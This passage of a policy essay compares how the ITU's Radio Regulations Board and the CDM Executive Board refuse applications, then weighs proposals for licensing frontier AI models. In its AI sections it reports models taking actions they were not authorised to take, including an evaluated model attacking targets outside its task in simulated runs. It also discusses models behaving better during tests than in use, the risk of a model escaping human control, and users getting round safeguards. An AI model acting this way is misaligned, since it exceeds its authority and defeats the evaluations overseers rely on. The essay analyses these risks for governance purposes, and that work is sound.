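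Press reports are a poor source for extending the count to earlier years, because they often describe a request for more information as a refusal. De Selding's *Regulators refuse Norway deadline-extension request for Viasat Inc. pending details on Airbus* reports that the Board asked Norway to bring specific documents to its next meeting. In 2020, Space Intel Report wrote that the ITU had "rejected" an Indonesian request, under a headline saying it wanted more information. Forrester's *ITU denies Globalstar request for extra time* (2026) reports another refusal in July 2026. But the article confuses the ITU with the American communications regulator, and the Board's summary doesn't list the case among that meeting's extension requests, so it isn't in the table.

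### What happens when the Board sends a request back

Sending a request back usually protects the applicant, because the Board tells the Bureau to keep the frequencies on record until the next meeting. In November 2025 Oman asked to move its deadline from 13 December 2025 to 8 November 2026. The Board never granted the extension, but in July 2026 it told the Bureau to keep Oman's frequencies until the end of the Board's October meeting, within nine days of the new deadline Oman had requested. Oman could still lose the frequencies if the Board eventually refused.

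The three requests that the Board granted in November were for satellites already launched or scheduled for launch. Indonesia's satellite was in space, India's launch had slipped to the day before its deadline, and Canada's operator had planned its next launch for that month. India needed only 11 extra days. Most of the requests that the Board sent back or refused were for longer extensions, including three years for one of Iran's networks and two years for Australia's. A short extension for a satellite on its way to orbit does little harm to other states and is easy to justify with evidence.

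Missing evidence alone rarely leads to a refusal. Iran gave no details of the manufacturer or the state of construction for one of its networks, and the Board still invited it to try again. Indonesia had "again not addressed" how it met the four conditions, but the Board found enough evidence in the file to grant the extension. In the British and Australian cases, the Board already knew that the operator had chosen a design it understood to be risky, and no further document could change that.

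### The British, Australian and Omani satellites

The British request concerned two networks, GANTS-2 and GANTS-3, at positions far apart over the equator. The operator planned to meet both deadlines with one small satellite, which would spend 90 days at the first position and then move to the second. The satellite launched in February 2025, but the vehicle meant to carry it to its final orbit had radio problems and couldn't steer.

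The Board noted that this vehicle, EPIC Aerospace's Chimera-Geo-1, was a cheap new model that had never flown. It concluded that the operator had known and accepted the higher risk of failure, so the failure was neither unforeseeable nor beyond the operator's control. The Board also noted that the operator had started discussing long-term satellites only in early 2025, three years after ordering the temporary one, and said the project appeared speculative. Whether a project is speculative isn't one of the four conditions, so the Board seems to have cared about whether a real service would follow as well as about the accident.

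Australia's request was for Optus 11, a much more serious project. Optus ordered the satellite from Airbus in June 2020 for delivery in May 2023, but it is now about four years late. Its deadlines fall in May 2027 and January 2028, depending on the frequency band, and it is unlikely to reach its position before 2029. The Board refused because Optus had chosen a complex design on a new platform and accepted the risk, which was almost the same reason it gave in the British case.

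Forrester (2026) reports in *ITU denies Australia's request for satellite launch delay* that the same problem has affected at least nine other satellites, for customers including Viasat and Intelsat. This suggests that Optus did nothing unusual and that its supplier was at fault. But if every buyer of a new platform could claim force majeure when the platform ran late, the seven-year limit would mean little for new technology.

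A drawback of the Board's reasoning is that it rewards operators for buying older designs. Optus said it had considered a less capable traditional satellite but found it wouldn't be commercially viable. The refusal in July 2026 at least left Australia ten months to find another satellite for the position before the first deadline, but the Board noted that Optus had so far found substitutes for only one of its frequency bands.

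Oman's case will test whether the Board applies this reasoning consistently. The Board earlier extended Oman's deadline to 13 December 2025, partly because launches often slip by a few days, according to Advanced Television's *Oman wins ITU permission for a satellite*. Like the British operator, Oman was relying on a small temporary satellite. It was due to launch on Chimera-Geo-2, the successor to the vehicle that failed the British operator. After that failure, the supplier stopped providing launch dates and Oman had to find another supplier.

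In July 2026 the Board noted that Oman's operator had also known and accepted the risk of a new vehicle, but it still found "elements" of force majeure and asked Oman to explain why it had chosen EPIC Aerospace. One difference is that Oman has made progress on its permanent satellite and on agreements with other states. If the Board grants the extension, British officials could reasonably ask whether it did so because Oman met the four conditions or because Oman's intentions were serious.

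Oman's request also drew a submission from Papua New Guinea in March 2026, as Malaysia had responded to Cyprus's request the year before. States seldom spend time on another country's satellite unless they have an interest in the outcome, such as a nearby network of their own. Papua New Guinea may also have wanted equal treatment, since the Board has rejected one of Papua New Guinea's own extension requests.

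### Open Cosmos and the Liechtenstein filings

Operators of large constellations must launch a tenth of their satellites by a first milestone and half by a second. In July 2022 the Board refused Liechtenstein a one-year extension for two constellations of 300 satellites each, planned by the company Rivada. Forrester (2022) reports in *OneWeb gets ITU deadline extension* that at the same meeting the Board gave France eight more months for OneWeb, which had lost its Russian launch and had 36 satellites confiscated.

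According to SpaceWatch.Global, Rivada said it had applied partly to draw attention to industry conditions, and it wanted 12 more months for every constellation under the same rules. That was closer to a request for a new rule than a claim about one event. A year later the Board waived Rivada's first milestone after the company secured financing from its parent, according to Via Satellite's *ITU Waives Rivada Constellation Deadline* (2023). The next targets were 144 satellites by June 2026 and another 144 by that September.

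Rivada and Liechtenstein then fell out, and the frequencies went to Open Cosmos, which planned a smaller constellation. On 12 January 2026, the Indian rocket it wanted to use for 24 satellites failed. Ten days later, Open Cosmos launched two satellites on a different rocket. According to Advanced Television's *Open Cosmos asks ITU for launch variation*, the company sent the Board a 25-page letter with supporting statements from five rocket companies, and had 11 satellites finished and 17 nearly ready.

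The Board still returned the request in July. Open Cosmos had only been negotiating a launch contract when the rocket failed, and it signed a new one on 12 June, two days after the deadline. The Board wanted proof that the company could have launched all 24 satellites in time if the rocket had worked. It also asked why the plan had changed so much since the 2023 waiver.

At its October meeting, the Board extended the deadline for one filing, 3ECOM-1, to 30 June 2027, the date Liechtenstein had requested, but refused more time for the other, 3ECOM-3. *Frist für liechtensteinisches Satelliten-Filing verlängert*, a Liechtenstein government press release, reports both decisions. On 3 November, Space Intel Report described the result as an extension that cut the constellation's size by 50 per cent, probably because the two filings were for constellations of equal size and the Board had extended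 only one.

In the Liechtenstein case, the Board refused in 2022, relented in 2023, asked for more evidence in July 2026 and split its decision that October, so the case doesn't show a Board growing steadily stricter. The Swedish operator Ovzon is another possible example of a refusal. According to Space Intel Report, in June 2023 it was heading for "another appeal" over its late satellite, but a repeated request doesn't prove an earlier refusal. Only a count across every meeting since about 2015 would show whether the refusal rate has risen.

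### Carbon projects that the CDM board rejected

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) allowed projects that cut emissions in developing countries to earn credits, which rich countries could use towards their own targets. A project qualified only if it was "additional", meaning it wouldn't have gone ahead without the income from credits. If a wind farm would have been built anyway, each credit let a rich country emit another tonne without any extra cut elsewhere.

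The developer first had to get approval from the host government and pay an accredited auditor to check the project. The auditor then submitted the project to the Executive Board, which had ten members and ten alternates. The project was registered automatically after eight weeks unless a state involved in it, or at least three board members, asked for a review. After a review, the board could approve the project, require corrections or reject it.

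| Period | New registrations (approximate) | Reviews and rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 60 | Few reviews and almost no rejections |
| 2006–2008 | 1,300 | Reviews became common and rejections rose to dozens a year |
| 2009–2011 | 2,600 | Rejections stayed high at first, then fell |
| 2012 | 3,200 | Few rejections compared with registrations |
| 2013 onwards | 650 in total | Few applications and few rejections |

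Over the whole period, the board registered about 7,800 projects and rejected fewer than 300, or less than 4 per cent of those it decided on. The refusal rate was probably closer to one in ten at its height. More than a thousand other projects did not get through the auditors' review.

Rejections rose after critics found that the CDM board was approving weak projects. Lambert Schneider (2007), in *Is the CDM Fulfilling Its Environmental and Sustainable Development Objectives?*, estimated that additionality was unlikely or questionable for roughly 40 per cent of registered projects. By then the board had brought in outside experts and more staff to examine applications, which gave members better grounds for requesting reviews. It also temporarily suspended several large auditing firms.

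In December 2009 the board rejected ten Chinese wind farms, although China hosted more projects than any other country. Later wind farms were paid less for their electricity than earlier ones, and board members suspected that the government had cut prices to make the farms appear to need carbon credits. China denied this. Gang He and Richard Morse (2010) argued in *Making Carbon Offsets Work in the Developing World* that additionality is very hard to establish where the state sets electricity prices.

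Several things could explain why rejections later fell. The board published clearer instructions for auditors and simpler rules for small renewable projects. Auditors who had seen colleagues suspended had good reason to stop weak projects earlier. In 2012 developers rushed to register because the European Union would not accept credits from most later projects outside the poorest countries. The price of credits then collapsed, which left little reason to apply. The yearly totals don't show whether applications improved or the board became more lenient.

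### Conditions that may make refusal possible

The two boards share some features that might make refusals easier, but not all of them.

| Possible condition | Radio Regulations Board | CDM Executive Board |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow published test | Yes, the four conditions | Partly, because additionality depends on what would have happened otherwise |
| Members who serve as individuals | Yes | Yes |
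| Rivals who gain from a refusal | Often | Hardly any |
| Modest stakes | Usually, but not for Optus 11 | Usually, because each project was one of thousands |
| Refusal as the default outcome | Yes | No |

A body doesn't need a default of refusal to turn applications down. The CDM board rejected some projects even though projects went through automatically unless someone objected. A default of refusal may still help the Radio Regulations Board, where an extension needs support from at least eight of the twelve members if they can't agree unanimously. But the CDM procedure suggests that a body with a default of approval can make refusals possible by letting a small minority demand a review. Three CDM board members could demand one, whereas opponents of a seabed plan need 24 votes and a majority in every chamber to reject it.

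Rivals aren't necessary for a refusal either. Other sellers of carbon credits gained almost nothing when the board rejected one project out of thousands. With satellites, a rival can gain a lot immediately, because its own network moves up the queue when an older one drops out. Rivals like Malaysia also have a reason to point out weaknesses that the applicant would rather omit, which may make the Radio Regulations Board better informed even where it doesn't make it stricter.

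Both boards have members who act in a personal capacity. Member states elect the Radio Regulations Board's twelve members by region (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026). The ITU's constitution bars its members from intervening in decisions that directly concern their own country, whereas the seabed rules let a state vote on a plan from a company it sponsors. Six members who took part in the July 2026 meeting won another term that November, so refusing Australia did not obviously ruin their chances.

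Having members serve in a personal capacity doesn't remove politics, though. Florens Flues, Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa (2010), in *What Determines UN Approval of Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Projects in Developing Countries?*, found that political and economic factors, as well as the quality of applications, affected the CDM board's decisions. A country's chances depended partly on whether it had a member on the board. There are too few satellite cases to test for the same effect. Five states received a final decision in the first two meetings counted here, and two were refused. Canada and India, which had nationals on the Board, both succeeded, but two refusals distributed at random among the five would have missed both countries 30 per cent of the time.

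A published test seems the most important condition for refusal, even though additionality was much harder to judge than force majeure. As Franck's view of clear rules would suggest, the Board could give the United Kingdom and Australia nearly the same explanation eight months apart, and neither could easily claim it had been singled out. Applicants must also be able to fail the test. The seabed extension rule is published too, but its good-faith standard seems much easier to meet.

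Fair procedure probably helps as well. The Board normally sets aside documents that arrive late. But according to ITU's *Minutes of the 100th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026), one member argued at the November 2025 meeting for accepting a late Iranian reply because the document it answered had been posted only two days before the deadline. The Board considered the reply for information. NORI's complaint against the Seabed Authority was largely that it had not received this sort of consideration.

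Having many similar cases may matter as much as any factor in the table. A board that handles ten requests at a meeting can refuse one without creating a crisis, and each decision sets a precedent for the next. The Seabed Authority's Council receives few new applications a year, so its first refusal would attract far more attention.

### Is refusing more time too easy a case?

The main objection is that a refused extension only lets a deadline run out. The Board doesn't have to order anyone to stop, and the operator can file again, though it gets a later place in the queue. Stopping a company that is about to start a profitable new activity would be much harder.

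The Board's record supports this objection. Iran has complained since March 2023 that Starlink terminals operate on its territory without permission. The Board has repeatedly urged Norway and the United States to have the operator switch them off, noting that the operator can do so, but they are still on. In July 2026 the Board confirmed that it has no power to suspend Starlink's frequencies over the matter. Its twelve members could turn down Australia, but they couldn't stop a service that was already running.

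The Board can cancel existing entries, but it does so mostly when nobody objects. It removed two Mexican networks in November 2025 and a Chinese one in July 2026 after each government failed to answer a letter and two reminders asking for proof that the satellite was still working.

The CDM doesn't answer the objection either, because its board could withhold credits but couldn't forbid a project. A developer could still build a wind farm that the board had rejected. If the board was right that the project wasn't additional, the wind farm would have gone ahead without the credits anyway.

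The ease of refusing an extension can't be the whole explanation, because the Seabed Authority's Council also decides extensions. It has granted at least 24 and has no known refusal, while the Radio Regulations Board refused two of the five requests it decided in the two meetings counted above. If the two bodies were equally likely to refuse, both refusals would fall among the Board's five decisions only about 2.5 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the decisions as independent, which they aren't, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the test each body uses and the people applying it matter too.

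CITES comes closest to a counterexample. Its member governments have voted against allowing commercial trade in ivory and rhino horn that some states wanted to start. They had no narrow test to apply, and a great deal of money was at stake. But most of that trade was already illegal, so they only had to leave a ban in place.

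## What AI licensing proposals say about refusal

No international body licenses frontier AI models yet. There are only proposals and a short record of companies and governments holding models back. The proposals are fairly detailed about what would need a licence, but most are incomplete on the voting rule, the funding or the right of appeal.

Many AI licensing proposals borrow from drug regulation. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. The paper suggests that frontier models may not yet meet the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs, but could later.

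### What would need a licence

Unlike a molecule, an AI model may change after a regulator approves it. Its developer or a customer can retrain it or connect it to new software, and Carpenter and Ezell note that either change can alter its risks. A body that required a new licence for every change would soon have more applications than it could read, but one that required none might approve a harmless version and have no control over later versions.

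ControlAI, a campaign group, offers a compromise in its brief for American lawmakers. A new model would get automatic approval if it were substantially similar to a licensed model and not significantly more capable. That would cut the workload, but developers would have a strong reason to present each new model as a minor update.

Another choice is whether to require approval before training or before release. Thieves can copy a model even if its developer never releases it, whereas a failed drug can be stored harmlessly. The risk of theft favours requiring approval before training, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval at both points, but only for the largest projects.

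Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, sketch three kinds of licence, all issued by national regulators:

- for developing and releasing any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs
- for companies that train large models
- for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects

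A developer that hid its project from the regulator would then still need a data centre willing to risk its own licence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It concentrates on AI training and is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely.

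| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval before training, with possible monitoring during it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

The treaty's upper limit is below the amount of compute some developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would therefore rarely require anyone to refuse a frontier model, because a general ban would already cover it, as one does for ivory under CITES.

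However, a fixed limit would allow more capable systems over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets a technical body propose new limits.

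### Who decides, and by what test

Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify states rather than license models. Before certifying a state, it would check that the state had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. National regulators would then license their own companies. For small states without a regulator, the organisation could inspect companies on request, but the state would still impose any penalty.

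The proposal leaves the voting rule open but mentions weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to keep powerful states involved. It also suggests reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The states whose certification mattered most would then help govern the body that certified them.

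Scher and colleagues propose that a run between the two limits could start only after inspectors representing the United States and China had both approved it in writing at the data centre. Either could refuse or demand changes. If each side independently approved 90 per cent of runs, 81 per cent would go ahead.

Part of the inspectors' test is whether the training code uses only techniques on an approved list. But the draft doesn't limit them to that reason for refusal, so one inspector could refuse a run that used only listed techniques. The draft also lets the technical body presume approval for some activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoes the exception.

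*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, relies on national regulators with "adequate independence" from politicians. A developer could release a model only with a valid safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. In a separate brief, ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes into these regulators. A Chinese regulator seems very unlikely to refuse a project that the Communist Party wanted, and an American one could also come under pressure to help domestic companies.

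*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes the most exact test. It argues for a treaty that would take effect if AI came close to escaping human control. Under it, a developer would have to show a regulator that its model's risk of escaping was below a threshold such as 0.002 per cent a year, a figure the essay takes from nuclear reactors.

Experience alone could never show that the risk of an incident is below 1 in 50,000 per year. The upper bound on the risk is three divided by the number of years without an incident, so a developer would need about 150,000 such years. Running 150,000 copies of one model for a year wouldn't be enough, because they would share the same flaws. The developer would have to rely on a theoretical calculation instead.

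Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve in a nuclear reactor fails. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and that trials are large enough to estimate how often it does. Experts can't yet list all the serious harms from frontier models, let alone give each a probability. A strict regulator applying the 0.002 per cent test might therefore refuse every advanced model, while a lenient one could accept almost any calculation.

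Tests of model behaviour don't solve this problem. Testers often attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during tests than in use.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends giving a network of AI safety institutes authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. This leaves the institutes more room for judgement than a single numerical threshold would, but a refused developer could more easily claim unfair treatment.

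### Who pays, and who can appeal

Under the draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council would pay for the regular budget. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so developers would not fund the body that judged them. Trager and colleagues discuss at length how to govern their organisation but don't settle who would pay for it. Carpenter and Ezell examine whether approval suits AI at all and don't propose a vote, a fee or an appeal.

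Under the draft treaty, if one state questions another's conduct, the second must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can rule on it. A government could perhaps use this procedure to contest a refusal, but the United States and China would then be reviewing a decision by their own inspectors.

| Question | Certification of states (2023) | Draft treaty (2025) |
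|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | States seek certification, and companies apply to national regulators | States report planned training runs, including those of their companies |
| What needs approval? | Large models, the companies that train them, and data centres | Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who decides? | An international body for states, with no voting rule chosen | American and Chinese inspectors, who must agree |
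| What is the test? | Whether the state has adopted the standards and can enforce them | Approved techniques, but inspectors may also refuse on other grounds |
| Who pays? | Not settled in the plan for governing the body | Members of the Executive Council |
| Can a refused developer appeal? | Not settled in the plan for governing the body | No appeal in the articles on training and disputes |
| What stops a refused applicant? | National law for companies, trade restrictions for states | Control of chips, then sanctions and possibly force |

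### What would stop a refused developer

Under certification, a company that lost its licence would face its own government's penalties. If the government did nothing, the international body could refuse to certify the whole country. Certified states would then ban imports of products that relied on AI from that country and stop selling it advanced chips.

Trager and colleagues take this idea from aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet international safety standards. But such a ban also hits companies that did nothing wrong. If a country had ten AI companies and one was reckless, refusing to certify the country would cut off all ten.

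Aviation bodies often help a country pass instead of refusing it. After an international audit in 2016 found a significant safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the concern was resolved. An AI body could do the same for a state that lacked expertise, but training wouldn't help if a state chose not to enforce the rules.

Trager and colleagues also consider making trade restrictions a condition of certification. Each state would have to write the restrictions into its own law, so it would take political effort to stop punishing a violator rather than to start. They acknowledge that states would find this harder to agree on. If a state with a large market then left, others might follow.

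The draft treaty would control the equipment by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in total in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that a developer with 16 hidden H100s could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Small violations would therefore be easy, but large ones would be slow unless the developer hid many more chips.

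If a state persisted, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or attack its data centres. A state could act on credible evidence without the Executive Council's approval, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The other approval bodies can call on far less force. The threat would be believable against a small country, but much less so against the United States or China.

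Keep the Future Human describes a less violent option, in which chips would perform only a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission. If the permitted amounts were small, a regulator could stop a developer by not renewing its permission, a control the Radio Regulations Board lacks over Starlink. But most existing chips don't have secure controls of this kind, and Scher and colleagues expect developing them would take another two to five years.

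Carpenter and Ezell say that one of the better reasons to think a regulator could detect unlicensed training is that it requires huge data centres. They are less confident about what would happen after detection. Even in the drug industry, companies often neglect tests that a regulator has ordered. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

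### Would it refuse or delay too much?

Some critics oppose any approval requirement. Carpenter and Ezell report that libertarian writers would rather rely on self-regulation and on lawsuits after harm occurs. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries have both lawsuits and approval. Lawsuits also work poorly for a disaster so large that the company responsible couldn't pay for the damage.

Delay is a stronger objection, because models go out of date much faster than medicines. If a model loses half its commercial value every six months, a 270-day review (WHO's target for its own work on a medicine) would eliminate almost two thirds of that value, even if the regulator approved the model. Users would lose the benefits in the meantime, and a rival in a country without reviews could take the market.

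In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 US law requiring proof that new drugs worked had more than halved the number reaching the market, without much improving their quality. Others replied that the number had started falling before the law. The dispute is relevant to AI because an official who approves a dangerous product will probably be blamed, while few people notice a good product that arrives late or never.

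Carpenter and Ezell also warn regulators not to choose the most restrictive response just because someone can imagine an existential catastrophe. A body that did so would refuse nearly everything. But they point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the tests before the decision, so a regulator that accepted tests the developer was already running would add less delay than the comparison with drug approval suggests.

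Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose purpose is to stop most advanced AI development. They accept that it would give up some benefits of AI, and they expect that it might have to last for decades. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify this. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could reasonably reject the treaty without disputing anything else in it.

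Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition, because a start-up may be unable to afford the tests and lawyers that a big company can. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval is probably easier to run in an industry with a few large firms, because the regulator can watch them all. If so, licensing would be most practical in the kind of concentrated industry that worries critics of monopoly.

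Some AI licensing proposals would introduce approval gradually. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, and regulators gained a veto over new drugs only decades later. AI regulators could start with registration and incident reports, then use what they learned to design better tests. Countries might also copy strict rules, as Europe did when it moved towards American drug standards, instead of competing to weaken them.

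Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious weakness in this approach. Drug regulators learned from disasters that harmed thousands of people but left society able to change the law. If the first AI disaster were bad enough, society might no longer be able to do so.

### How companies and governments have held models back

Developers have made most known decisions to withhold a model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then released it that November. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

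OpenAI's decision to give up a product launch probably cost it money. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself, and it can reverse the decision without anyone's approval. A competitor with the same results could have released its model.

Outside evaluators often test models before release, usually by agreement with the developer, but they generally cannot block a release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, on 3 September 2026, more than three weeks before the institute published these results. The decision to release the model was OpenAI's, and the safeguards may have made it reasonable.

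Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee under a White House accord of 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so the auditor has no legal power to stop a release.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies several promising tools in American law, including the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding. None was designed for licensing AI, and the institute concludes that a strong licensing system would almost certainly require new legislation.

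Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a more direct power under the EU's AI Act to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

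A developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval, so this is not a licence. Sales continue until the Commission acts against the model. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and make any promised safety measures binding, so negotiated fixes may be more common than withdrawals here too. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no public report of the Commission using its power to restrict or withdraw a frontier model.

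Governments have blocked AI services under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control over their data and adding an age check. The order concerned privacy, not dangerous capabilities, but it showed that a national regulator could interrupt a leading AI service and get changes quickly.

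China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The checks cover political content as well as safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024. Like WHO's list of medicines, that figure leaves out applicants that failed or gave up.

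## Whether a frontier AI licensing body could refuse

The explanations for rare refusals can be turned into an argument that an international body licensing frontier AI models could never say no:

1. A licence would be worth so much that developers would apply even with weak models.
2. When the body objected, developers would offer changes, and it would accept them whether or not they solved the problem.
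3. The states with the leading developers would choose a voting rule that protected them.
4. The body would need developers' models, computing power and staff, so it couldn't afford to antagonise them.
5. A refusal would anger the United States or China, and either could ignore it.

If all of this is true, the body would receive bad applications and approve them. The claim about weak applications means only that the body couldn't count on developers to hold back bad models, not that it couldn't refuse them. Of the other problems, the political consequences of refusing are the hardest to address, because good design can reduce the rest.

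### Would weak applications still come?

Suppose an application costs 50 million dollars to prepare and a licence is worth 2 billion. A developer that cares only about expected profit should apply whenever its chance of approval is above 2.5 per cent, a threshold that would deter very few developers.

But frontier developers would apply again and again. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next approval. The same could hold for AI. If a weak model has a 10 per cent chance of approval, applying is worth 200 million dollars before costs. But if a refusal led to closer checks that delayed the developer's next model by a month, at a cost of 300 million, the 90 per cent chance of refusal would mean an expected loss of 270 million. That is more than the 200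 million gain, so the developer would do better to hold the weak model back.

This wouldn't deter a developer that is running out of money and has no next model to protect. It also depends on developers believing the body would refuse nine in ten weak models.

Having few applicants makes refusal harder in another way. A body that decides five applications a year can't treat refusal as routine the way the Radio Regulations Board can. But the number of applicants would depend on where the body set its threshold. Carpenter and Ezell note that cheaper training could let many smaller organisations build new models, and that these organisations would have less money for testing and reporting. If the threshold stayed the same, the body would then get more practice at refusing, but also more work.

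### Which faults can a developer fix?

A recent American case shows how quickly a ban can turn into a negotiation. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

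Two weeks later, about 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether this fixed anything. Anthropic said the attack it had seen exposed only minor weaknesses, which other widely available systems shared. If so, the models may not have needed repair. If Anthropic was wrong, promises about future conduct would not have removed the weaknesses, and the conditions the commerce secretary described included no specific change to the models.

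Some faults are easier to repair than others:

| Fault | Possible fix | When the fix might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Users can get round the safeguards | Retrain the model, add filters or limit who can use it | Attackers keep finding new methods |
| The model can help someone make a biological weapon | Remove the knowledge, or admit only vetted laboratories | The developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), so anyone can retrain it |
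| The model does things its users didn't authorise | Retrain it or restrict the tools it can use | It has learned to behave well only during tests |
| The developer can't protect the model from thieves | Improve security before training | Someone has already copied the model |

The developer also has to be willing to make the fix. If retraining costs 300 million dollars and the licence is worth 2 billion, the developer will retrain only if it thinks the chance of refusal would otherwise be above 15 per cent.

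Delay would put more pressure on an AI developer than on a seabed contractor. If a model loses half its value every six months, a one-month delay costs the developer about 11 per cent of that value, or 220 million dollars on a licence worth 2 billion.

Negotiation replaces refusal only if the body accepts fixes without checking them. To avoid this, it could repeat the failed test on the revised model, run new tests the developer hasn't seen, and refuse the licence if the fault remained.

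### Who would control the evidence?

Governments and outside evaluators now test models mostly on terms that developers accept voluntarily. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order requires security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and a procedure for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is covered, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026).

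The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. An international body couldn't test American models if Washington stopped developers from handing them over.

Money is a smaller problem for today's evaluators than access. The British government funds its AI Security Institute. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, said as of 2025 that it took no payment from developers for evaluations, though it had used free access and computing credits from them. Both organizations need developers to give them access to their models.

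How much access evaluators get can decide the result. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 test runs. An evaluator with 100 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. With 1,000 runs the chance is 63 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 95 per cent. A developer that allowed only 100 runs would get a clean result about nine times out of ten without hiding anything. Even at 1,000 dollars a run, 3,000 runs would cost 3 million dollars, far less than the licence would be worth.

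Other evidence is harder to obtain. Carpenter and Ezell report that many developers hesitate to share information about their models and may not document their internal tests in detail. By contrast, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and collect hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter.

A licensing body would have a stronger position than a voluntary evaluator. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators can set rules for testing largely because companies need the results to get approval. If developers needed a licence to release a model, an AI body could likewise reject any application that came without full access to it.

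Staff would be harder to secure, because many people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or might want to. The body could use the random assignment and repeat checks that worked in Gujarat, and could also bar staff from joining a company soon after judging its model. A long bar would put off good candidates, so the body would have to pay them well.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

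On 19 November 2026, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026). He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

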